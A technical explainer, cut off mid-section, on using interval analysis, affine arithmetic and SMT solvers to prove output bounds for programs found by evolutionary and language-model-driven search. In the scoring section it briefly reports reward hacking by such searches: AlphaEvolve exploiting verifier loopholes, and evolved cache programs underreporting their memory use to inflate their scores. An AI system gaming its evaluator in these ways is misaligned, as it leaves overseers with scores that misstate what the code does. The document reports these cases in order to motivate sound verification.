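# Can static analysis guarantee the output bounds of programs found by search?

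## What is being guaranteed, and at what point in the search?

In program search, a computer writes many programs, runs them, keeps those that do best on some measure, and builds new programs from them. Engineers and researchers have used it to find controllers for industrial machines, rules for which items a cache should discard, and short formulas for mathematical functions. Static analysis examines a program's text, without running it, to establish facts that hold on every run.

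A program found by search comes with a score that measures how well it did on the inputs tested. But an engineer who connects that program to a steel mill or a memory manager needs to know that its output will stay within a permitted range on every input it may receive.

### How a program search runs

The oldest form of the method is genetic programming, which *X-evolve* (2025) describes as an evolutionary technique that explores a space of programs built from a given set of functions and terminals (the functions' inputs and constants). In a recent example from Google, *AutoNumerics-Zero* (Real, Rossini and colleagues, 2026) evolved short programs that approximate functions such as 2^x. The search starts from empty programs. In each cycle it selects parents that combine high accuracy with few operations, then randomly edits each one by inserting an operation (+, −, × or ÷), deleting one,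 or reconnecting a link between operations. An inner routine tunes the new program's numerical constants. The search then measures the program's error on a sample of points and adds the program to the population.

Newer systems replace the random edit with a language model. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve as a loop with two components, a generator and an evaluator. The generator is the language model, which rewrites some of the better-scoring programs. The evaluator is fixed code, normally supplied by the user, that runs each new program and returns a numerical score. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes such a loop in more detail. The model receives a parent program sampled from a database and returns search-and-replace edits to it. The evaluator scores the resulting child program, and the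 database ranks it by score or diversity and deletes other programs when full. According to *AgenticEvolve* (2026), FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and OpenEvolve share this evolutionary outer loop. *AgenticEvolve* also keeps the loop, but lets a persistent agent run its own experiments between formal evaluations.

A candidate program is any program that the search proposes, scores, and then keeps or discards. How hard a candidate is to analyse depends partly on what wrote it. Random edits over four arithmetic operations yield a short list of arithmetic steps. A language model writes ordinary code, with branches, helper functions and arrays, and AlphaEvolve can evolve files of several hundred lines.

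### The guarantee

Let f be a candidate program, D the input ranges (the set of inputs for which someone claims the guarantee), and l and u the declared bounds, the lowest and highest values that the output may take. The user fixes D, l and u before the search begins. The guarantee is then:

for every x in D, l ≤ f(x) ≤ u.

A program with several outputs has a pair of bounds for each. *From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for controllers for hot steel rolling, in which a heated slab passes repeatedly between rollers until it is thin enough. Each controller reads ten numbers about the slab and the mill. It returns a height reduction between 0 and 50 mm, a waiting time between 1 and 120 seconds, and one of seven rolling velocities. The guarantee covers all three outputs, but only for inputs inside D.

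A search optimises a different kind of statement. Banerjee, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEVerA*, whose system generates programs that call language models, write the two next to each other. The usual objective is to find the f that maximises

(1/n) × [R(x₁, f(x₁)) + … + R(xₙ, f(xₙ))],

where R is a reward and x₁ to xₙ are the n inputs in a fixed dataset. They add a hard constraint: for every x, if Φ(x) holds then Ψ(x, f(x)) must hold. Φ is a condition on inputs and Ψ a condition on outputs. The output-bound guarantee is the case in which Φ means "x lies in D" and Ψ means "f(x) lies between l and u". The objective is a sum over n inputs and the constraint ranges over all of them, so a high value of the first does not imply the second.

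### Why a score cannot establish it

The smallest of the programs that Real and colleagues evolved for 2^x shows the gap. It uses two operations, and with its constants rounded it computes

f(x) = 2.12586 / (2.04138 − x).

On the interval from 0 to 1, the true function 2^x runs from 1 to 2, so a programmer might well declare the bounds [1, 2] and write other code that relies on them. The evolved program rises steadily from about 1.041 at x = 0 to about 2.041 at x = 1, so the lower bound holds throughout the interval. The upper bound fails for x above about 0.978, where 2.04138 − x drops below 2.12586/2 = 1.06293.

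The faulty stretch covers about 2.2% of the interval, so a single test at a uniformly random point misses it with probability 0.978. Ten independent tests all miss it with probability 0.978^10, or about 80%, and a hundred all miss it about 11% of the time. With a thousand tests, the chance that all of them miss is negligible.

Real and colleagues did use samples of that size, with 1,000 random points for tuning the constants and roughly 10,000 for scoring the result. On average, about 200 of the scoring points would fall in the faulty stretch. The evaluator would still not flag the program, because it measures the largest relative error and doesn't check whether the output exceeds 2. About 4% was the lowest error their search achieved with two operations, so this program survived.

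An evaluator that compared each output with the bounds would catch this fault but might miss one that fewer inputs trigger. If the violating inputs make up a fraction p of D, n independent random tests miss them all with probability (1 − p)^n. For p equal to one in a million, 10,000 tests miss the fault 99% of the time. Many searches run far fewer tests. Siboni and colleagues scored each controller on eight rolling scenarios of at most 25 passes, so a function of ten variables was tested on at most 200 input states. In *Vulcan* (2025), Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues evolved rules for renting cheap but interruptible cloud machines and scored candidates on a fixed 5% of their 21,600 cases. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026), a paper on controllers for mobile networks, ran every candidate in its main experiment on the same 16 simulated traces. Fixed inputs keep the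 scores comparable, but any region they miss stays untested for the whole run.

With declared bounds of [1, 2.05], the two-operation program does satisfy the guarantee, but passing any number of random tests would not prove it. Testing every possible input would prove it, and a computer can do this for a single input between 0 and 1, because that interval contains only about a billion numbers in the common 32-bit floating-point format. With ten such inputs, there are too many combinations to test.

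The probabilities above also assume that the tests were not used to choose the program. A search does use them this way, which favours candidates that benefit from whatever the evaluator leaves unchecked. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in the problem setup. One source of loopholes was a verifier that replaced a global constraint, such as a function being positive everywhere, with a discrete version of it.

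Dwivedula and colleagues met a similar problem when they let a language model evolve cache programs without restrictions. Several programs, including the best-scoring one, reported 16 bytes of bookkeeping data per stored object while allocating up to 40. The cache then admitted more objects than it had room for, which inflated the hit rate. In a separate trial with a coding agent, one of ten programs released the same piece of memory twice (a double-free bug), and the tests never triggered it. Both faults passed through the same kind of run-and-score loop, though neither concerns numerical output bounds.

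People who use these systems for mathematics also establish general guarantees outside the search. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) leaves it to the mathematician to get from a pattern on a finite test set to a general statement. Real and colleagues proved error bounds for their most important programs separately, after the search.

### What a checker can answer

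A static check takes the program's text, the input ranges and the declared bounds, and returns one of three verdicts. "Proved" means that the output stays within the bounds for every x in D. "Refuted" means that the output falls outside them for some x in D, and a good checker supplies such an x. For the two-operation program and the bounds [1, 2], x = 0.99 is a counterexample because it gives about 2.022. "Unknown" means that the checker neither proved nor refuted the bounds. The audit tool of Siboni and colleagues has the same three outcomes, except that it defers an unresolved property to testing.

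A checker is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if it proves every true property. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a useless checker can be sound by always returning "unknown" or complete by always returning "proved".

Other writers sometimes swap the terms "sound" and "complete". Meyer, in *Soundness and completeness*, explains why with the example of a bank's fraud filter that occasionally rejects a legitimate purchase. The filter is incomplete if the goal is to stop fraud, but a customer who expects a valid card to work would call it unsound. The labels depend on which property one wants. Here we want outputs to stay within bounds, so an unsound checker is one that can accept a program whose outputs exceed them.

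No checker for unrestricted programs can be sound, complete and certain to finish. This follows from a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, and it can be shown directly for output bounds. Suppose such a checker existed. For any program a and input i, we could write a program t that ignores its own input, runs a on i, and then returns 3. We could then use the checker to test t against the bounds [1, 2]. If a stops on i, t returns 3 and breaks the upper bound. If a runs forever, t never returns a value, so it never breaks a bound. The checker could therefore determine whether a stops on i, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program and input. If failing to return also counts as a violation, the same argument works with t returning 1.5, because t then meets the requirement exactly when a stops on i.

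A checker generally can't be sound, complete and certain to finish, so a checker used for a safety guarantee is usually incomplete: it returns "unknown" for some safe programs. For the guarantee to hold, the user must treat "unknown" as a rejection.

The impossibility argument depends on t being able to run an arbitrary program, and a small enough language rules this out. The evolved 2^x programs are finite lists of additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions, with no loops. Algebra is enough to check the bound for the two-operation program. Its denominator is positive on [0, 1], so f(x) ≤ 2 exactly when 2.12586 ≤ 2 × (2.04138 − x), that is, when x is at most about 0.978. Alfred Tarski showed that an algorithm can decide every statement of this kind about the real numbers, with any number of variables. The general procedure can take impractically long on large programs, so it may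 time out, which amounts to answering "unknown". It also assumes exact arithmetic, which computers do not perform.

Restricting the language does not always guarantee output bounds. Anvil, the language that Dwivedula and colleagues designed for generated code, excludes recursion and unbounded loops, so every program in it terminates. It also guarantees memory safety and freedom from memory leaks. A terminating program can still return a number that is too large, so output bounds need a further restriction or a separate check.

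### Where in the search the bounds can apply

The earliest place to guarantee output bounds is the language or interface in which the proposer writes. If the language cannot express an out-of-range output, individual candidates don't need to be checked for one. In their cloud-rental task, Dwivedula and colleagues restricted the output to three values, one for each permitted action: rent the cheap machine, rent the dependable one, or wait.

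A static check can also run between the proposer and the evaluator. It discards candidates it cannot verify, so the search never spends simulation time on them. Banerjee and colleagues verify programs this way during the search and return each program that fails to the language model with the verifier's error. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), the filter is instead a second agent that reviews candidates and rejects those that exploit the evaluation function before they enter the database. This may catch a good deal of cheating, but the agent's approval is a judgement rather than a proof and gives no assurance about untried inputs.

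An audit runs the check after the search has ended, on the programs that someone might deploy. It can use slower methods because it handles fewer programs, but by then the search may have used its whole budget on candidates that fail. Siboni and colleagues' audit of their controllers takes a median of 0.05 seconds per controller, and they propose moving it into the search loop as a filter.

The last place to guarantee bounds is the running system, where a runtime guard (trusted code around the program) checks, clips or replaces each output. Clipping computes g(y) = min(u, max(l, y)), which keeps the result within the bounds whenever f returns an ordinary number. The guarantee then applies to g(f(x)), not to f. Siboni and colleagues used such a guard during the search, clipping the controller's actions to the permitted ranges before every step. The height reduction has 501 levels, numbered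 from 0 to 500, so a controller that outputs 700 gets the same reward as one that outputs 500, and the reward does not favor programs that stay within the bounds without clipping.

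## How does interval analysis bound an output, and how tight is the bound?

Interval analysis is the simplest static check that can prove an output bound. It replaces each input with an interval from the lowest to the highest value that input may take. Then, for each operation in the program, it computes an interval that contains every value the result can take. If the final interval lies inside the declared bounds, every permitted input produces a permitted output.

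*Interval analysis* (Alefeld and Mayer, 2000) begins the history of the method with Archimedes, who bounded π using the areas of polygons drawn inside and outside a circle. Ramon Moore's 1966 book brought the method into numerical computing. In the 1970s, Patrick and Radhia Cousot applied it to programs as part of abstract interpretation, a general theory of static analysis in which the analyser tracks simple sets that contain all the values a program can reach, instead of the exact values.

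### The rule for each operation

Suppose that x lies in [a, b] and y lies in [c, d]. Then:

- x + y lies in [a + c, b + d];
- x − y lies in [a − d, b − c];
- x × y lies between the smallest and the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd;
- x ÷ y lies in [a, b] × [1/d, 1/c], provided that [c, d] does not contain zero;
- min(x, y) lies in [min(a, c), min(b, d)];
- max(x, y) lies in [max(a, c), max(b, d)];
- x clipped to the range from l to u lies in [min(u, max(l, a)), min(u, max(l, b))].

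For the steel-rolling controllers of Siboni and colleagues, for example, the slab is between 5 and 110 mm thick and the target thickness is between 5 and 15 mm. The thickness still to remove therefore lies in [5 − 15, 110 − 5], which is [−10, 105]. If the program then clips this number to between 0 and 50, the interval becomes [0, 50].

Interval multiplication needs all four products of an end of one interval with an end of the other, because multiplying by a negative number can turn the smallest factor into the largest result. For [−2, 3] × [−5, 1] the products are 10, −2, −15 and 3, so the answer is [−15, 10]. *Interval Arithmetic and Interval-Aware Operators for Genetic Programming* (Dick, 2017) and *Interval Analysis in Industrial-Scale BMC Software Verifiers* (Menezes, Manino and colleagues, 2024) both misprint the rule in a table, multiplying the two ends of the same interval. Their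 software may not contain this error, but a checker that copied the printed rule would be unsound. It would return [−15, −2] for this example, which excludes the possible result −2 × −5 = 10.

Other functions are easy to bound if they never decrease. *Automating Pruning in Top-Down Enumeration for Program Synthesis Problems with Monotonic Semantics* (Johnson, Krishnan and colleagues, 2024) notes that the tightest interval for an increasing function f on [l, u] is [f(l), f(u)], so the analyser only has to evaluate f twice. This covers exponentials, logarithms and rounding to whole numbers. The best controller in the rolling study computes a target reduction of thickness × (1 − e^(−s)), where s is 0.8, 0.4 or 0.1 depending on the grain size of the steel. With s in [0.1, 0.8], 1 − e^(−s) lies in about [0.095, 0.551], and the target reduction in about [0.48, 60.6] mm. The upper bound exceeds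 the permitted 50 mm, and the formula can reach it, since a 110 mm slab with s = 0.8 gives 60.6 mm. Later code in the controller has to bring the number back into range.

Papers differ on how to handle division when the divisor's interval contains zero. Alefeld and Mayer leave the result undefined, Dick marks the whole formula as invalid, and Menezes and colleagues return (−∞, +∞). If the result is an infinite interval, a later clip can hide a possible division by zero. For example, if a program computes 1/x for x in [−1, 1] and clips the result to [0, 50], the analysis gives [0, 50] and the bound appears to be proved. But at x = 0, ordinary Python code stops with an error and returns no number. A checker therefore has to report a possible division by zero separately from the output interval.

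The two-operation program for 2^x passes this test. It computes f(x) = 2.12586 / (2.04138 − x) for x in [0, 1]. The subtraction gives [1.04138, 2.04138], which does not contain zero, and the division gives about [1.041, 2.041]. This proves the declared bounds [1, 2.05] for all real x between 0 and 1.

A counterexample such as x = 0.99 refutes the bounds [1, 2]. The upper end of the computed interval is also above 2, but this is not enough to refute them, because a computed interval may be wider than the true range.

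### Branches and loops

Where a program branches, the analyser follows both sides and merges the results into the smallest interval that contains them. It can also use the branch condition to narrow an interval. In a branch that runs only when x ≤ 10, it cuts off the interval for x at 10, and if no values remain, the branch is unreachable.

The same rolling controller sets its waiting time with a branch. If the steel is more than 25 K above its target temperature, the wait is 5 + 35 × q seconds, where q is (temperature error − 25)/125, clipped to the range from 0 to 1. Otherwise the wait is 1 second. The temperature lies between 800 and 1523 K and its target between 1073 and 1273 K, so the error lies in [−473, 450]. In the hot branch the error lies in [25, 450], so (error − 25)/125 lies in [0, 3.4] and q, after clipping, lies in [0, 1]. The wait therefore lies in [5, 40] in the hot branch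 and [1, 1] in the other. The merged interval, [1, 40], is within the permitted 1 to 120 seconds. Because a single interval cannot have a gap, it also includes waits that the controller never produces, such as 3 seconds.

A loop may run any number of times, so the analyser must find intervals that hold at the top of the loop on every pass. It starts with intervals for the values that enter the loop, applies the loop body to them, merges the result with the intervals it already had, and repeats. When another pass adds nothing, the intervals have reached a fixed point.

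Repeating the analysis of a loop until the intervals stop changing can take very long. Consider a counter i that starts at 0 and rises by 1 while i < 100. The intervals at the top of the loop are [0, 0], [0, 1], [0, 2] and so on, and they settle only after 100 passes. With an unknown limit, they might never settle. Analysers therefore use widening. After some number of passes, they replace an upper end that is still rising with +∞ and a lower end that is still falling with −∞. The counter's interval becomes [0, +∞), which the next pass leaves unchanged.

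Widening is a major source of imprecision, according to *Invariant Generation through Strategy Iteration in Succinctly Represented Control Flow Graphs* (2012), but a further step called narrowing can recover some of the lost precision. The analyser analyses the loop body once more, starting from the widened interval. The condition i < 100 cuts [0, +∞) down to [0, 99], adding 1 gives [1, 100], and merging with the starting value gives [0, 100], which is exact.

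Narrowing does not always help. *Non-Relational Numerical Abstract Domains* (Miné, 2016) gives students an exercise with a loop in which X starts between 0 and 10 and Y starts at 100. While X ≥ 0, the program subtracts 1 from X and adds 10 to Y. The interval for X settles at [−1, 10]. The upper end for Y rises by 10 on every pass, so widening sets it to infinity, and narrowing cannot lower it because no condition involves Y. For whole numbers, Y actually ends between 110 and 210. The analyser returns only that Y is at least 100, so a checker trying to verify any upper bound on Y must return "unknown".

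Evolved formulas such as the programs for 2^x avoid this problem because they contain no loops, but a language model's programs often have them. If a loop runs a fixed and modest number of times, the analyser can write out every pass and apply the ordinary rules, though this makes the program longer.

### Why no output escapes

The output bound is sound because each rule computes an interval that contains the result of the operation whenever x and y lie in their intervals. The inputs lie in their intervals by assumption, so the first intermediate result does too, then the second, and so on to the output. Alefeld and Mayer call this inclusion the fundamental property behind nearly all applications of interval arithmetic.

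A branch preserves the property because the merged interval contains the results of both sides. For a loop, the fixed point contains all the values that enter, and if it contains the values at the start of one pass, it also contains those at the start of the next. By induction, it contains the values at the start of every pass. Widening only enlarges intervals, so the result may be less precise but still includes every possible value. Narrowing is safe because it applies the same sound steps to an interval that already contains every possible value.

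The argument assumes exact arithmetic. On a computer, the analyser must also round the lower end of each interval down and the upper end up, and allow for the rounding in the program it analyses.

### The dependency problem

The bound for the two-operation program, 2.12586 / (2.04138 − x), is exact because x occurs only once. Moore proved that interval evaluation returns the exact range of a continuous function whenever each variable occurs only once in the expression.

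The variable x occurs twice in x(1 − x). On [0, 1], this function rises from 0 to 0.25 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0, so its true range is [0, 0.25]. Interval analysis gives [0, 1] for both x and 1 − x, so it gives [0, 1] for their product. The product could reach 1 only if x and 1 − x were both 1, which is impossible. The bound is too wide because the analysis treats each occurrence of a variable as if it could vary independently. This widening is called the dependency problem.

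The result depends on how the formula is written in the program. Written as x − x², the same function gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1]. Written as 0.25 − (x − 0.5)², with squaring as a single operation, it contains x once and gives exactly [0, 0.25]. If the program computes the square as an ordinary product, x occurs twice and the result is [0, 0.5]. In a search that scores only the outputs, the version that is easiest to bound scores no higher than the others.

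The dependency problem can remove a bound entirely when an expression involves division. *Robust Symbolic Regression with Affine Arithmetic* (Pennachin, Looks and de Vasconcelos, 2010) gives the example 1/(1 + x × x) for x between −2 and 2. The true values lie between 0.2 and 1, but the product rule gives [−4, 4] for x × x. The denominator's interval is then [−3, 5], which contains zero, so the analysis cannot bound the quotient.

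Repeated variables do not always do much harm. The most accurate program that Real and colleagues evolved for 2^x uses ten operations. With its constants rounded, it computes

u = x + 5783.533/x,

v = u + 15141.98/u − 250.5525,

f(x) = (1 + 501.1049/v)^8.

Here x occurs twice in u, and u twice in v. The first division is the main obstacle. The program's domain runs from just above 0 to 1, and a checker that uses [0, 1] and returns (−∞, +∞) for any divisor containing zero gets no bound on f. Because x is never negative, a finer rule can place 1/x in [1, +∞). Then u is at least 5783.53, v is at least 5532.98, 501.1049/v lies between 0 and 0.0906, and f(x) lies in about [1, 2.0009]. The true maximum is 2 to within rounding, so the repeated variables loosen the upper bound by less than 0.001.

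### Cutting the input range into pieces

The simplest way to tighten a loose bound is to split the input interval, analyse each piece, and merge the results. For x(1 − x), the two halves [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1] each give [0, 0.5]. With four quarters, the outer two each give [0, 0.25] and the inner two each give [0.125, 0.375], so the merged bound is [0, 0.375].

With an even number k of equal pieces, the upper end is 0.25 + 1/(2k). Halving the width of the pieces halves the excess over 0.25, which mathematicians call linear convergence. Proving that the output never exceeds 0.26 takes 50 pieces, and proving that it never exceeds 0.2501 takes 5,000. No finite number of pieces proves the bound 0.25 itself, although it is true. A user who wants a proof by subdivision should therefore declare bounds somewhat above the largest value the program reaches.

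A different formula converges faster. The mean-value form, which Moore introduced according to *On the evaluation of rational functions in interval arithmetic* (1981), bounds f on an interval X with midpoint c by

f(c) + f′(X) × (X − c),

where f′(X) is an interval containing the slope of f everywhere on X. For x(1 − x) the slope is 1 − 2x. On [0.25, 0.5] the midpoint value is about 0.234, the slope lies in [0, 0.5], and X − c is [−0.125, 0.125]. The result is about [0.172, 0.297]. Plain intervals give [0.125, 0.375], which is twice as wide.

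On the whole interval [0, 1], the mean-value form brings no such gain. The midpoint value is 0.25 and the slope lies in [−1, 1], so the result is [−0.25, 0.75]. This is as wide as the plain interval result, [0, 1], and its lower end is worse, so a checker could no longer use it to prove that the output is never negative. On [0, 2] the mean-value form is wider, with [−3, 3] against [−2, 2]. *Taylor forms* (Neumaier, 2002) warns that formulas of this family can do worse than plain intervals on wide ranges. Since both results are sound, a checker can compute both and keep only their overlap, which on [0, 1] is [0, 0.75].

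The mean-value form is tighter on narrow intervals because it multiplies the slope's interval by X − c. If X has width w, both factors have widths proportional to w, so the error from the dependency problem shrinks like w². Plain evaluation lets the separate occurrences of x differ by up to w, so its error shrinks only like w. For x(1 − x) with an even number k of pieces, the mean-value form's upper bound exceeds the true maximum by 3/(4k²). Ten pieces are enough to prove a bound of 0.26, and 88 are enough to prove 0.2501.

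Real and colleagues used this method to prove the accuracy of their programs. They needed to bound the relative error, f(x)/2^x − 1, in which x occurs in both the numerator and the denominator. For the two-operation program, plain intervals on [0, 1] give about [−0.48, 1.04], an error of up to 104%. Their procedure instead bounds the slope of the error on an interval and uses it to limit how far the error can move from its value at the midpoint. If the resulting error bound is not small enough, the procedure halves the interval and repeats these steps on each half. They proved an error of at most 0.0415 for the two-operation program and 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ for the ten-operation one. An error bound also bounds the output, since the values of 2^x are known.

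Even the faster method overestimates the range near a maximum or minimum, which is where an output bound usually comes closest to failing. On an interval of width w that ends at the peak of x(1 − x), the true range has width w², but the mean-value form returns a range of width 2w², which is twice too wide however small w becomes. Neumaier describes how methods that search by splitting accumulate many small boxes around the peak, because the bounds there are never quite tight enough to discard them.

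### Keeping track of what depends on what

Affine arithmetic addresses the dependency problem by writing each quantity as a central value plus multiples of "noise symbols", which are unknown numbers between −1 and 1. Two quantities that depend on the same input share a symbol, so their variations can cancel.

For x in [0, 1], the representation is x = 0.5 + 0.5ε. Then 1 − x = 0.5 − 0.5ε, with the same ε. Their product is

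0.25 + (0.25 − 0.25)ε − 0.25ε².

The linear terms in ε cancel, leaving 0.25 − 0.25ε². A simple version of the method, which Pennachin and colleagues describe and use to screen formulas in genetic programming, replaces the squared term with a new noise symbol of the same size. That gives 0.25 ± 0.25, or [0, 0.5]. The true range, [0, 0.25], is half as wide because −0.25ε² is never positive, while the new symbol can take either sign.

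| Method for x(1 − x) | Bound on [0, 1] | Bound on [0.25, 0.5] |
|---|---|---|
| True range | [0, 0.25] | [0.188, 0.25] |
| Plain intervals | [0, 1] | [0.125, 0.375] |
| Plain intervals, two pieces | [0, 0.5] | [0.156, 0.313] |
| Plain intervals, four pieces | [0, 0.375] | [0.172, 0.281] |
| Mean-value form | [−0.25, 0.75] | [0.172, 0.297] |
| Affine arithmetic | [0, 0.5] | [0.188, 0.281] |

Affine arithmetic can also give looser bounds than plain intervals. If x and y are independent and both lie between 2 and 8, their product is at least 4. The interval rule gives this lower bound, but the affine rule gives −14. A program that then takes the logarithm of the product would look unsafe under the affine bound when it isn't. Pennachin and colleagues therefore compute the bounds both ways at every such step and keep the tighter lower and upper bounds.

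Some analysers track relations between variables, but plain intervals treat every combination of values within their ranges as possible. For the rolling controllers, these combinations include slabs already thinner than their target, which is why the thickness still to remove came out as [−10, 105]. Siboni and colleagues exclude such slabs from their random tests, but plain intervals cannot express the condition that the thickness is at least the target.

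Miné's *The Octagon Abstract Domain* presents an analysis that stores constraints of the form ±x ± y ≤ c for every pair of variables. With "target − thickness ≤ 0" among them, the thickness still to remove lies in [0, 105]. Octagons do not help in the loop where Y rises by 10 as X falls by 1, because the useful fact is that 10X + Y stays between 100 and 200, and octagon constraints cannot include the factor of 10. Convex polyhedra allow any linear constraint, including this one. When X reaches −1 at the end of the loop, the constraint gives exactly 110 ≤ Y ≤ 210.

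### What a tighter bound costs

Subdivision takes a lot of computation when a program has many inputs, because cutting each of n inputs into k pieces produces k^n boxes. A rolling controller has ten inputs, so halving each gives 1,024 boxes, quartering each gives about a million, and cutting each into 50 pieces gives about 10^17. Splitting only the inputs and regions that matter can greatly reduce the number of boxes, but in the worst case it still grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

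A Taylor form extends the mean-value form by carrying a polynomial through the program, along with an interval for the remaining error. Neumaier gives the storage for n inputs and degree d as proportional to the binomial coefficient (n + d choose d). For ten inputs, that is 286 coefficients at degree 3 and 3,003 at degree 5. He finds that Taylor forms work well for complicated functions on narrow ranges, but delay the exponential growth very little in global optimisation.

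Relational analyses instead need more computation at each operation. The computation for an interval operation grows in proportion to the number of variables. For octagons, memory grows with the square of that number and time with its cube, so doubling the number of variables makes an operation take about eight times as long. For polyhedra, the computation grows exponentially, according to *Evaluating Design Tradeoffs in Numeric Static Analysis for Java* (2018). Large programs can require a compromise. Astrée, a commercial analyser for control software, uses intervals, octagons and many more specialised domains, but not polyhedra, according to Miné (2012), in *(Non-Relational) Numerical Abstract Domains*. It checked Airbus code of up to a million lines for run-time errors in about 40 hours and raised no alarms. Because Astrée is designed to be sound, the absence of alarms amounts to a proof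 that the code has no such errors.

### Asking a solver for a counterexample

An SMT solver, a tool that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can all hold at once, approaches the bound from the other side. The checker describes the program as constraints and adds the claim that the bound fails. To prove that x(1 − x) never exceeds 0.25 on [0, 1], it asks for values satisfying

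0 ≤ x ≤ 1, y = x(1 − x), y > 0.25.

If no such values exist, the bound holds for every x. None exist here, because 0.25 − x(1 − x) equals (x − 0.5)², which is never negative. The solver can therefore prove the exact bound, which subdivision could only approach. It avoids the dependency problem because it uses the same value for both occurrences of x. When the bound is false, the solver returns an input that violates it. With "y > 0.2" in place of "y > 0.25", it could return x = 0.5.

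The tool that Siboni and colleagues built around the solver Z3 must first translate a program. A branch becomes an expression of the form "if the condition holds, this value, otherwise that one", and a clip becomes two nested expressions of that form. The translator handles ordinary arithmetic, comparisons, minima, maxima and rounding. It cannot handle array indexing, several operations from the numerical library NumPy, or calls to helper functions, all of which language models often use. When a program contains one of these, the translator must treat the affected variables as unknown, because if it kept an older value, the solver would prove a statement about a different program.

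A solver can also run out of time, particularly on products of variables and long chains of branches, and the time it needs is difficult to predict. Interval analysis visits each operation of a loop-free program once, so its running time is easy to predict even when its bound is loose. It therefore makes sense to try intervals before a solver, or to use them to shrink the solver's problem.

### What intervals added to an industrial verifier

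Menezes and colleagues measured the second of these uses in ESBMC, a C verifier that Intel uses on its firmware. ESBMC does bounded model checking. It turns all runs of a program up to a certain number of steps into constraints, gives them to an SMT solver, and then raises the limit. The team added an interval analysis that runs before the solver. The intervals let ESBMC delete unreachable code, replace expressions that can take only one value, and add facts about the variables in each loop.

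Researchers ran ESBMC with and without intervals on 9,537 programs from an international verification competition, allowing two minutes of processor time for each. Without intervals, ESBMC timed out on more than half of them.

| Result | Without intervals | With intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Programs correctly proved safe | 2,611 | 2,789 |
| Violations correctly found | 1,657 | 1,654 |
| Unsafe programs wrongly called safe | 7 | 7 |
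| Timeouts | 5,112 | 4,848 |
| Out of memory | 119 | 208 |
| Competition score | 6,655 | 7,008 |

The score rose by about 5%, almost entirely because ESBMC proved more programs safe. It solved 202 programs only with intervals and 27 only without them. Many of those 27 were hardware models with thousands of variables, where computing the intervals used up the time or memory. Both versions gave the same seven wrong verdicts, so the intervals did not cause them, but these errors show that an established verifier can still be unsound on particular programs. On programs that both versions solved, the average processor time hardly changed, at 11.1 seconds against 10.9.

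In one experiment, more precise intervals barely improved the score. On the groups of programs that intervals affected most, a version that skipped interval arithmetic and got its information mainly from the program's conditions scored 4,874. Adding arithmetic with widening raised the score to 4,876. Arithmetic without widening lowered it to 3,989, because the analysis timed out on many more programs before their loops reached a fixed point. The safety of most of the programs tested depended on flags, events and loops. The output bound of an evolved formula depends on its arithmetic, so this experiment gives no reason to expect precision to matter as little there.

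The largest gain came on Intel's power-management firmware, about 190,000 lines of code that adjust a processor's frequency to prevent heat damage. ESBMC reached a verdict in eight hours with intervals, but had not finished after three days without them. This is good evidence that intervals save time on large programs. However, the eight-hour analysis unrolled each loop only once and skipped the checks for division by zero and array limits, so its verdict does not cover every run of the firmware.

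## Does checking bounds help or hinder the search?

A bound check inside the search loop changes which programs survive to be used in building the next ones. The check can save time, because the search need not run a candidate that has already failed it. It can also remove good candidates, because the computed interval may be too wide to prove a bound that the candidate satisfies. Most of the evidence comes from symbolic regression, the search for a formula that fits measured data, where researchers have used interval checks since 2003.

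### Formulas that blow up between data points

Genetic programming assembles formulas at random, so it often produces divisions by zero and logarithms of negative numbers. The traditional remedy is a "protected" operator, such as a division that returns 1 when the divisor is zero. This prevents crashes, but the output can still be very large when the divisor is close to zero. Suppose the training points lie 0.1 apart and a formula contains the term 0.001/(x − 0.55). At the nearest training points, 0.5 and 0.6, the term changes the output by only 0.02, so it barely affects the training score, but at x = 0.5501 it adds 10 to the output.

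An interval check finds the problem without testing any point. For x in [−1, 1], the divisor lies in [−1.55, 0.45], which contains zero. Maarten Keijzer built this check into genetic programming in 2003. As Pennachin and colleagues describe the system, it gave an infinite error to every formula that might contain an asymptote, so the search never chose such a formula as a parent. It also rescaled each formula's outputs to fit the data as well as possible before scoring the formula.

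Pennachin and colleagues compared four versions of the search on Keijzer's 15 test problems, running each version 150 times. The first used protected operators. The second and third rejected formulas that might have asymptotes, using intervals and affine arithmetic respectively. The fourth also checked output bounds. It extended the range of the training targets by half its width at each end and rejected formulas whose computed output range fell outside. For 6 sin(x) cos(y), training targets that spanned [−6, 6] would give an allowed range of [−12, 12].

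The versions differed greatly on the four hardest problems, each with 20 random training points. The table shows the percentage of runs whose final formula did worse on test data than predicting the average would.

| Target function | Protected operators | Intervals | Affine arithmetic | Affine, with output bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xy + sin((x − 1)(y − 1)) | 83 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| 6 sin(x) cos(y) | 98 | 33 | 43 | 4 |
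| 8/(2 + x² + y²) | 84 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| x³/5 + y³/2 − y − x | 73 | 8 | 4 | 1 |

Rejecting asymptotes brought most of the improvement, and the output bounds removed nearly all the remaining failures. But the bounds made the training data harder to fit on six of the 15 problems. For 6 sin(x) cos(y), the training error was 33% with affine arithmetic alone and 53% with output bounds added, where 100% is the error of always predicting the average. On that problem and on 8/(2 + x² + y²), the search with plain intervals also found very accurate formulas somewhat more often. Pennachin and colleagues suspect that a search that rejects more candidates needs a larger population.

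### What rejection does to the population

Dick examined what happens to the population when a search rejects many of its candidates. The test problem was x^y, with x and y between 0 and 1. Each of 100 runs had 20 training points and a population of 200 formulas. Without interval checks, the search fitted the training points faster, but with unprotected operators it failed to find a meaningful formula in 82 of the 100 runs. With checks, the formulas did much better on new points.

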